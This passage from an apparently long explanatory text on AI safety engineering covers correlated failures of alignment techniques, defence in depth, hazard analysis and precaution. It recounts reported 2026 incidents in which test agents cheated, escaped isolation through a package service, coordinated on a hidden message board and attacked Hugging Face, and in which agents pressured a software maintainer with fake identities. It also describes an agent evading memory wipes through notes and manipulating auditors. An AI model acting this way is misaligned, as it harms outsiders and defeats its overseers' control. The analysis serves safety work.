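| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

A third safeguard with the same weakness hardly helps, because it only makes coincidental joint failures rarer, and most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. The company would do better to replace the second safeguard with an unrelated one, even a fairly poor one. If the replacement fails 5 percent of the time but shares no cause with the first, the joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, less than half of 0.00108. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions over techniques that fail less often but in the same conditions as the rest.

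Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of past failures. Developers of AI safeguards have no comparable records, so the 10 percent here is only an illustration. The model is also crude, since a real shared cause may defeat only two of three safeguards, or weaken all three without defeating any.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai asked how far this problem affects alignment, the attempt to train AI systems to act as people intend. They compared seven techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training rewards the ones they prefer. AI feedback replaces the human raters with a model that follows written rules. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will perform better than the imperfect training it received. In debate, two AI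 systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and their combined work is used to train a stronger system. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

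They then considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail. This is how their detailed analysis assigns them:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; debate unclear |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
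| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification; Scientist AI unclear |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
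| Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are the cheapest to add to today's models, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. They suggest that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI, because private companies are unlikely to accept its cost. They also favour combining debate with representation engineering, which they believe would prevent almost all of the failures if the two are compatible.

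Some of these conclusions fit the analysis poorly. In their discussion, Dung and Mai describe representation engineering as vulnerable only to models that pretend to be aligned. But their detailed analysis also calls dangerous generalization a key failure mode, since the training may teach a model to deceive more effectively. Debate has the same weakness, so the recommended pair shares a failure mode with most of the other techniques. They also rank iterated amplification among the techniques with the fewest failure modes, although their analysis suggests that it may be prone to deception and collusion. Including those two, it has four failure modes, while representation engineering has two.

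A yes-or-no classification also doesn't measure how strongly failures are correlated. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that models pretend to be aligned, and each of three techniques fails half the time if they do and never otherwise. Each technique then fails 10 percent of the time overall. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together 0.1 percent of the time. If they share the condition but otherwise fail independently, the figure is 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5 percent. That is 25 times the rate under independence, but a quarter of the rate for a single technique. Dung and Mai's table would look the same if all three were certain to fail whenever models pretended to be aligned.

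The cost condition also differs from the others because a technique that costs too much may still work well where somebody pays for it, whereas the other conditions can defeat a technique already in use. The assignments rest mostly on argument. For example, Dung and Mai had no test showing that the effects of narrow bad training would spread under AI feedback, and inferred it from the method's resemblance to human feedback. They call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which could catch some of these failures.

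Their finding about the three cheap techniques still holds despite these objections. All three reward a model for outputs a supervisor approves of, so a model that can fool one supervisor has a good chance of fooling another. A developer who uses all three shouldn't count them as three independent layers.

### Common causes in a deployed system

The paying agent's company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it builds two monitors from the same base model as the agent, with different instructions. Of 1,000 forged invoices, 900 are crude and 100 are skilful. Each monitor misses 1 percent of the crude ones and 91 percent of the skilful ones, so each misses 9 + 91 = 100, or 10 percent of the total. Both monitors will miss about 83 of the skilful forgeries, even if their errors within that group are independent. If the company assumes independence across all 1,000 invoices, it will expect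 both to miss only about 10. The estimate is too low because both monitors perform badly on the same kind of forgery, which can happen without collusion or malfunction.

A monitor from another developer would probably help, but less than it might seem, because the two models may have learned from much of the same public text. It is safer to use a different sort of check, such as having a clerk phone the supplier on a number already in the company's records, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the invoice looks.

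Safeguards can also depend on the same infrastructure. The hospital might use a separate program to detect unfamiliar X-rays before they reach the classifier. If both programs receive their images through software that converts the new scanner's files incorrectly, a tumour could disappear from the image before either program processes it. At the company, the agent, the monitor and the logs might all be controlled from one administrator account, so that a single wrong setting could disable both the monitor and the logs.

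A team's assumptions are harder to find than a shared account. If the same people write the agent's instructions, the monitor's rules and the tests, and they assume that suppliers never change their bank details by email, they will probably leave that case out of all three. The tests then won't reveal the omission.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents instead communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

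The agents' difficulties with the test seem to have started this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answers by cheating. Their reasoning text shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answers, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the attack was mainly a search for information about that program. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

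Before the test began, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the models' full ability. It also left out both the standing instructions that steer its commercial agents away from harmful actions and the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. All three safeguards were missing because OpenAI was testing the models under research conditions, so they could not back one another up. OpenAI also had a monitor that reads models' reasoning, but did not run it on these evaluations.

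The remaining safeguards were the isolation of the agents, the general security tools, and the staff who responded to those tools. The barrier between the agents and the barrier to the internet shared a weak point, an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents misused this service to communicate with each other and exploited previously unknown weaknesses in it to reach the internet.

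Detection worked better than the outcome suggests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The technical report from OpenAI gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
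| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage found that someone had taken control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and, on 20 July, linked its agents to Hugging Face |

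The attack on Hugging Face took place between the last two rows, mostly from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last of these to the afternoon of 13 July, after the company's security team cut network access. The attack was already weakening by then. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of the main coordinators they identified, and that the agents had learned little of use about the scoring program.

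Hugging Face's defenders thus ended the attack without knowing where it came from. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) adds that Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI read about the incident and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI's security tool raised the alarm that led the company to the agents only six days after the attack had ended. The safeguard that worked belonged to Hugging Face, which had its own staff and systems, and OpenAI had no part in designing it.

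### Attackers that keep their progress

The usual calculation for defence in depth treats failures as random events, which poorly describes agents that keep trying. Suppose an agent gets past each of two barriers in 1 percent of its attempts. If it must pass both in a single attempt, it needs 10,000 attempts on average. But if it can save whatever got it past the first barrier, it needs about 100 attempts for each barrier, or 200 in total. The message board let the agents save and share their progress, and Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

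OpenAI now argues that every security goal needs multiple independent controls, because agents would then have to get past all of them simultaneously. But agents can get past the controls one at a time unless defenders notice the first breach and undo it before the agents reach the next barrier. OpenAI tried to undo a breach in early July by rebuilding the package service, which also erased the message board. Within about two days, agents had found other weaknesses, regained internet access and set up another board.

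The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 that were active on the board during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Some declined because they recognized the activity as unethical, but their refusal did little to protect Hugging Face while hundreds of others shared tools and passwords. OpenAI found in later experiments that its commercial instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. They may not make a collective attack 100 times less likely, however, because one agent's discovery can draw in the rest.

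OpenAI also believes that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor with hindsight about this incident, and an alert doesn't stop anything by itself, as the events of 27 June show. OpenAI's new response rule may therefore matter as much as the monitor. Staff are now expected to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June the test kept running unless somebody decided to stop it.

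Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its commercial safeguards are stronger than its research ones. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from the company and saw more than a thousand transcripts. But they had only six days on its premises and did not set out to confirm its report.

### A similar incident at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two.

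In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had, but unlike OpenAI it had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to escape to get it. The sandbox that protected AISI's own systems held, though no agent tried to break out of it. AISI's instructions didn't forbid the agents from using the internet against outsiders, because such a rule hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

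On 28 July, a general security monitor noticed unusual data leaving one of the systems. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, whereas OpenAI had let its test continue after the alert of 27 June. But the agents' activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody was using a monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempt from succeeding.

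The two incidents happened in separate organisations but had some of the same causes. Both involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. At AISI, errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the challenge within its rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. Both organisations also relied on an earlier judgment about how much freedom agents could safely have in a test. AISI says that its settings were common practice, and that it didn't revisit them quickly enough as models improved. If a laboratory and an outside evaluator test models in the same way, they may overlook the same danger and so may not be independent safeguards.

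The software maintainer and Hugging Face's security team were both independent of those assumptions. But neither had agreed to be part of anyone's safety plan, and a developer can't count on the next outsider being as careful.

### Can more safeguards cause more accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more basic objection to adding more safeguards. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that designers and operators don't foresee, and where events follow one another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A safeguard is one more part, so it creates new interactions. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow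 of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

OpenAI's package service is a close parallel. The company used it partly as a safeguard, so that agents could install software without contacting public websites directly, but the service became the agents' main route to the internet. OpenAI's new defences include more network controls, more sensors and tools that can halt tests across the company, and each of these will need access to other systems. OpenAI acknowledges some of the danger in its technical report, warning that several apparently unrelated changes can combine to open a gap and that agents may attack the controls themselves. Perez likewise argues that failure should be treated as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems such as AI agents, and that the law should prepare for cases in which the means of stopping them fails.

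Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and other researchers reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that run such systems with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to constant training, close attention to small anomalies and overlapping checks by different people. They also found that authority can pass to whoever sees the problem. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a junior sailor can halt a landing. On this view, redundancy works if the organisation using it is good enough.

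Neither a good safety record nor a single accident can settle the dispute, because Perrow claimed only that accidents will happen eventually, and his opponents can always blame the organisation. In the OpenAI case, Perrow's theory explains how a protective service became a way out, while the research on reliable organisations better explains the missed warnings. Staff had seen the message board weeks before the attack, and a clearer duty to report and stop might well have prevented the attack.

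AI developers may find it hard to match those organisations' record, though. An aircraft carrier's crew repeats similar landings thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas a laboratory tests a new model because it doesn't yet know what the model can do. Safeguards that suited the previous model may not suit the new one.

Perrow's argument also favours removing a connection over adding a monitor. Developers can often install the software that agents need before a test, so the agents don't need a package service while they run. Working without a package service makes some tests less realistic and rules out others. After the attack, OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes.

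## Preventing harm at its source

When OpenAI removed the package service, it took the step that safety engineers usually try first. Under the hierarchy of controls, they prefer to remove the hazard or, failing that, substitute something less dangerous. They then add engineered protection, and rely on procedures and warnings only for the risk that is left. For example, a workshop that cleans metal parts in a flammable solvent could, in order of preference, buy parts that need no cleaning, switch to a water-based detergent, enclose the bath and install a fan to draw off the vapour, or train its staff and put up a "no smoking" sign.

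The measures are ordered by how much has to go right after each one is adopted. The no-smoking sign works only if everybody obeys it every day, and the fan protects people only while it runs. The detergent won't catch fire even if the fan has broken and somebody is smoking.

### Inherent safety

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, developed this idea after an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974. The plant held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid under pressure, and a temporary pipe gave way. Much of the industry responded by adding protective equipment. Kletz asked why a plant needed to hold so much of the liquid, and called his 1978 article on the subject "What you don't have, can't leak". He recommended using less of a dangerous material, replacing it, using it under milder conditions, and making plants simpler.

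The Bhopal disaster of 1984 illustrates Kletz's point. Water entered a tank at an Indian pesticide factory that held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, and the gas that escaped killed thousands of people. The factory had a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cool and a flare to burn off escaping gas, but neither was in service that night. The chemical was only an intermediate used to make the pesticide, and Kletz pointed out that a factory could use it as fast as it made it and store almost none.

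A fail-safe ranks below inherent safety because it leaves the hazard in place and protects people only if it works when they need it. Where two railway lines cross, ice can hold a signal's arm at "clear" and let trains collide. If a bridge carries one line over the other, trains can't collide at that crossing, whatever the signals show.

Removing one hazard can introduce another. In the 1930s, refrigerator makers replaced toxic gases such as sulphur dioxide with CFCs, which don't poison people or burn. Decades later, chemists discovered that CFCs destroy the ozone layer.

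### Leaving a capability out

AI developers and their customers can follow roughly the same order.

| Step | For the paying agent | For a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Give the agent no access to the bank | Don't connect the model to dangerous tools |
| Substitute | Use an agent that only drafts payments | Train the model without most texts on a dangerous subject |
| Engineered protection | Have the bank enforce limits on accounts and amounts | Run the model on the developer's servers and screen requests |
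| Procedures and warnings | Instruct the agent not to pay new accounts | Publish terms of use |

The Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give similar advice in joint guidance on agents. They suggest that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes before handing them to an agent, and that they use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the company shouldn't have an agent that pays invoices by itself. It could pay its rent and electricity by standing order and have the agent draft the other payments for a clerk.

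The agencies offer this as expert advice, without measurements to support it. The case for it is mostly logical, since an agent without bank credentials can't send money. But the agent can still turn a forged invoice into a neat draft for the clerk. If the clerk approves drafts as readily as users approve the requests of Anthropic's coding agent, the restriction will do more to shift the mistake from the agent to the clerk than to prevent it.

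### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on a full collection of web text and others on filtered versions. The researchers tried to filter out biology that might help someone make a weapon, and measured the models' knowledge of it with harmless questions on related topics.

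The filter flagged every document that contained two or more terms on a blocklist. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42 percent of the main training text. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, which cut the share removed from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

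Some of the original test questions could be answered without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They observed no loss in ordinary ability on questions from 53 subjects outside the filtered area or on tests of common sense and reading.

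The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by further training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text on the unwanted subject. The models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so computing power isn't much of an obstacle. Getting suitable text may be harder, because the text and test questions used in this research cost more than $200,000 to produce.

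But the filtered models could still use the unwanted information when given a passage containing it. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with such a passage. Kletz's principle therefore applies only partly to a filtered model that can search the web, because the model can look up some of what the filter removed.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored near chance on medical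 exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology, other sciences or the humanities. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though commercial models are far larger than any they trained.

Neither experiment tested an actual dangerous ability. "No loss" refers only to the subjects the developers wanted to keep, and a model that fails medical exams would be of little use to a hospital. O'Brien and colleagues add that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

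According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering training data seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Filtering would therefore do very little to make the agent that pays invoices safer. The agent needs no rare knowledge to pay a forged invoice, and it may need to have read about invoice fraud to recognise a forgery.

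### Narrowing what an agent may do

Least privilege is an old computer security rule that each program should have only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides it into several levels for agents. A company can limit which tools the agent sees, whether it may use a tool at the current step, which recipient and amount it may enter, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent may pass on to another agent.

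Restricting what the agent may enter is especially useful against forged invoices. The payment tool could accept only an invoice number and look up the supplier's account number in the company's records. The agent would then have nowhere to enter the forger's account number, however convincing the invoice is.

The tool has to enforce this limit, because models are bad at limiting themselves. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports tests of four models that managed their own use of permissions, with 500 attacks on each model in each of two set-ups. On average, 90.55 percent succeeded against agents that decided one step at a time, and 79.05 percent against agents that planned first. More capable models tended to be easier to manipulate, because they were better at following complex instructions. The researchers crafted the attacks carefully, so a typical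 forger would probably succeed less often.

Permissions can also combine in ways nobody intended, a problem that *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) addresses. If one agent may update supplier records and another may pay any supplier on record, together they can pay a forger, even though neither could do so alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then alter contracts and approve payments, and these actions appear in the logs only as the work of a trusted agent.

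Narrow permissions also block legitimate work, such as updating the records of a supplier that has changed banks. *Authorization Architectures* recommends counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these effects.

### Staged release and usage rules

In a staged release, a developer or customer starts by giving the system few users or little access, and expands only if the results are good. A company might let an AI agent pay 50 small invoices a week to long-standing suppliers, and raise the limits after a few months. The hazard remains, but it can do less damage while people are still learning about the system.

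The developer must also be able to reverse a stage that goes badly, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. They propose open access to weak models and recorded, revocable access to the strongest. Regulators would decide which models belong in each group. Toh and Jain have no results from trying this.

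Usage rules rank lowest because somebody has to follow them each time. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because it has permission to write to those files. A rule against deleting logs might have stopped it, but withholding that permission would have made the deletion impossible.

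Rules can still help prevent harm. In experiments OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face incident, its commercial instructions and software made attacks much rarer, but it tested the two together, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed.

### Starting from parts or from commands

A company can't remove a hazard it doesn't know about. One of the oldest ways to look for hazards is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s. Engineers list a system's parts, the ways each could fail, and what would happen if it did. Many then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

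Multiplying the ratings can mislead by giving very different risks the same score. A scanner that often jams might score 3 × 5 × 2 = 30, and a very rare fault that could bankrupt the company might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30.

Khlaaf's more basic objection, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), is that FMEA suits hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures come from the design and persist until someone changes it. A search for broken parts also tends to miss harm that arises when working parts interact, as when the agent pays a forged invoice, though a careful analyst could still add "pays the wrong account" to the list. FMEA remains useful for the scanner, but Khlaaf would use it only as part of a broader analysis.

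System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from commands. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular situation, or the failure to give a necessary command. The analyst doesn't have to assume that anything is broken.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues, even though each tool works as intended.

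### STPA on the paying agent

The analysis begins with the losses that people want to avoid. Doshi and colleagues find these by asking what each affected party values and then reversing it. The company values its money, and its suppliers value prompt payment and privacy. The analyst then works out which system states, called hazards, could lead to each loss, and reverses each hazard to get a constraint.

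| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The company loses money | H1: The bank holds an order to pay an account that doesn't belong to the supplier | Every payment order must name an account the supplier has confirmed |
| A supplier goes unpaid | H2: A valid invoice is about to fall due and nobody is dealing with it | Somebody must pay or review every valid invoice before it falls due |
| A supplier's bank details leak | H3: The agent has put one supplier's details in an email to another | The agent's emails must not contain other suppliers' details |

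The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The finance manager sets the agent's instructions and limits. A clerk confirms new account numbers and can suspend payments. The agent sends orders to the bank. Information returns through bank statements, the agent's daily report and supplier complaints.

This drawing shows two weaknesses. The clerk learns about payments mainly from the agent's own report, so a mistaken payment may be reported as correct. The agent also takes account numbers from invoices, which someone could forge.

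The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways it could be unsafe.

| Command | Not given | Given when it is unsafe | Given too early or too late | Lasts too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a payment | A valid invoice goes unpaid (H2) | The order names a forger's account (H1) | The agent pays before the clerk has confirmed a new account number (H1) | Doesn't apply, because an order is a single event |
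| The clerk suspends payments | Forged invoices keep going through (H1) | Valid invoices fall due although nothing was wrong (H2) | The clerk acts after the midnight payments have gone out (H1) | Payments resume before anyone has removed the forger's account number (H1) |

The last step is to find out why each of these might happen. The agent might order a payment to a forger because it assumes the newest invoice has the right account number, or because another agent has already copied that number into the supplier records. Its instructions might also reward it for clearing invoices quickly. The clerk might suspend payments too late because the daily report lists the forged invoice as "matched", or because the clerk would have to answer for any late fees. Or the clerk might act in time, but the suspension might stop the agent without stopping payments already scheduled at the bank.

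These causes lead to requirements. Doshi and colleagues sort theirs by whether a program outside the agent should block an action, require it, allow it automatically or ask a person to confirm it. For the company, the program could:

- block payments to accounts outside the supplier records, and block every agent from editing those records;
- require the agent to pay each valid invoice or pass it to the clerk three days before it falls due;
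- allow payments under $5,000 to accounts the company has paid before;
- ask the clerk to confirm any new account number by phoning the supplier on the old number.

The clerk's list of payments should also come directly from the bank, and a suspension should hold scheduled payments as well as stop new ones. The company might well have thought of the phone call without STPA, but it could more easily have missed the source of the clerk's list, because a daily report from the agent looks like a safeguard.

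Doshi and colleagues checked their own rules with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a set length, for one that breaks a rule. Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but it found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result is promising but preliminary, because Alloy examined a simplified description of the system rather than a working agent. The rules also depend on correct labels, so the agent can still reveal a private appointment if somebody labels it as public.

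### STPA at an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent it doesn't trust for its own research. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this scenario, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the arrangement is safe enough. The main worry was that the agent might send the company's secret code to outsiders. A weaker but trusted model and a human auditor check the agent's work, and software wipes the agent's memory between tasks.

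Mylius traced one hazard to four unsafe control actions and found possible causes that the sketch had not made explicit. The security team might notice an attempt to send out code but delay the shutdown, because managers want the research finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. The memory wipe might fail because of a bug, with nothing to verify that it worked. Even if the wipe worked, the agent might get around it by leaving itself notes in files it is allowed to edit. The agent might also persuade the auditor to approve bad work, especially if the same auditor always deals with it.

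Several of these causes involve people and organisations, which engineers can easily overlook if they concentrate on the model. But the comparison favours STPA somewhat, because the original researchers had not tried to make their sketch exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges this and adds that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The study describes one analysis of an imagined company, so it can't show how many real hazards STPA would miss.

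Two of the findings look more realistic after the Hugging Face incident, which happened ten months later. OpenAI's agents saved their progress on a message board inside the package service, much as the imagined agent might leave notes in files. OpenAI also let its test continue after the alert of 27 June, although the reported reason was a judgment by on-call staff, not commercial pressure.

The method also takes less work than its paperwork suggests. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. Google estimated that finding these defects at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

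### What prevention can miss

STPA covers only what the analyst includes in the diagram of the system. An analyst at OpenAI might have drawn the package service as a supplier of software without considering that agents could leave messages in it. Sending a message through the service would then not have been on the list of commands, so checking the four ways a command can go wrong would have been little help.

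General-purpose models make this problem much worse. Engineers assess a driverless car for a defined set of roads, speeds and weather, called its operational design domain. Khlaaf argues that general models have no such limits and have too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risks properly. She recommends defining a domain for each application. The company with the paying agent can do this, but the developer that rents out the model doesn't know what its next customer will build. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. Doshi and colleagues limited their method to agents with a specific task because they couldn't see how to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

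Some abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. A model that can find a weakness in a hospital's software can help an attacker exploit it or help the hospital repair it first, so removing this skill would hurt the hospital too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution for scientific knowledge. A developer could filter a subject out of the model and then supply it through a database that only trusted users can access. This would rely on the models' ability to use a passage they are given, which was a weakness in the experiment. The approach probably wouldn't work as well for hacking, because much of that skill comes from general programming ability, which few developers would want to filter out.

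One reply to these objections is that people can learn about hazards from each other's accidents and near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, so pilots have a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed. For AI, Mylius suggests using reported incidents to check whether an STPA found the right causes.

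The speed of reporting also matters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026, and AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July. A detailed warning in those five days could have led AISI to reconsider its own test settings. But reporting helps only with hazards that cause small accidents before large ones, or that hurt one organisation before the rest.

Staged deployment can reveal hazards that nobody anticipated, as long as they are common enough. If a certain kind of fraud appears in 1 of every 10,000 payments, a trial of 1,000 payments has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999^1000). The company would need about 30,000 payments for a 95 percent chance, and somebody would still have to notice the fraud. During the trial, a $500 cap limits the loss from the first forged invoice to $500, although a forger who learns about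 the cap may wait for the company to raise it.

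## When precaution is justified

Precaution means taking safeguards against a serious harm without waiting for proof that the harm will occur. A company whose AI agent pays invoices can learn from a trial with a $500 cap because it can afford to lose that much to the first forged invoice. A developer can't learn this way from a failure that might kill thousands of people, so it has to choose its safeguards before the first such accident, when nobody can yet prove it would happen.

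### Prevention and precaution

Environmental lawyers use "prevention" more narrowly than safety engineers do, to mean action against a known harm whose probability can be estimated. They use "precaution" for action against a harm whose extent or probability is still uncertain. A limit on asbestos would once have been a precaution, but it now counts as prevention because scientists have established that asbestos causes lung disease. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that people often disregarded the danger because the link had not been proved, and that by the time it was, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

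The hospital classifier mostly calls for prevention, since the hospital can test it on scans from the new scanner and count the errors. A general-purpose model that might help somebody make a biological weapon calls for precaution, because there are no past cases to count. Decision theorists also describe a worse position, called ignorance, in which people don't know all the possible outcomes.

### Weak and strong wordings

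*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) traces the principle to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still reject a measure because it costs too much.

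In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and went further. Their statement, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, including minor and reversible ones, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. It also requires the decision to be open and democratic and to consider every alternative, including no action.

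Few activities could continue if their proponents had to prove them absolutely safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more moderate reading of this burden of proof, in which proponents have to show safety to a set standard. This gives a developer a reason to investigate its own model, which it may prefer not to do if the model counts as safe until somebody shows otherwise.

Sunstein also reports four versions of the precautionary principle that the law professor Richard Stewart distinguished. They would have quite different consequences for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

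| Version | What it would mean for the model |
|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Doubt about the danger is no reason to reject safeguards |
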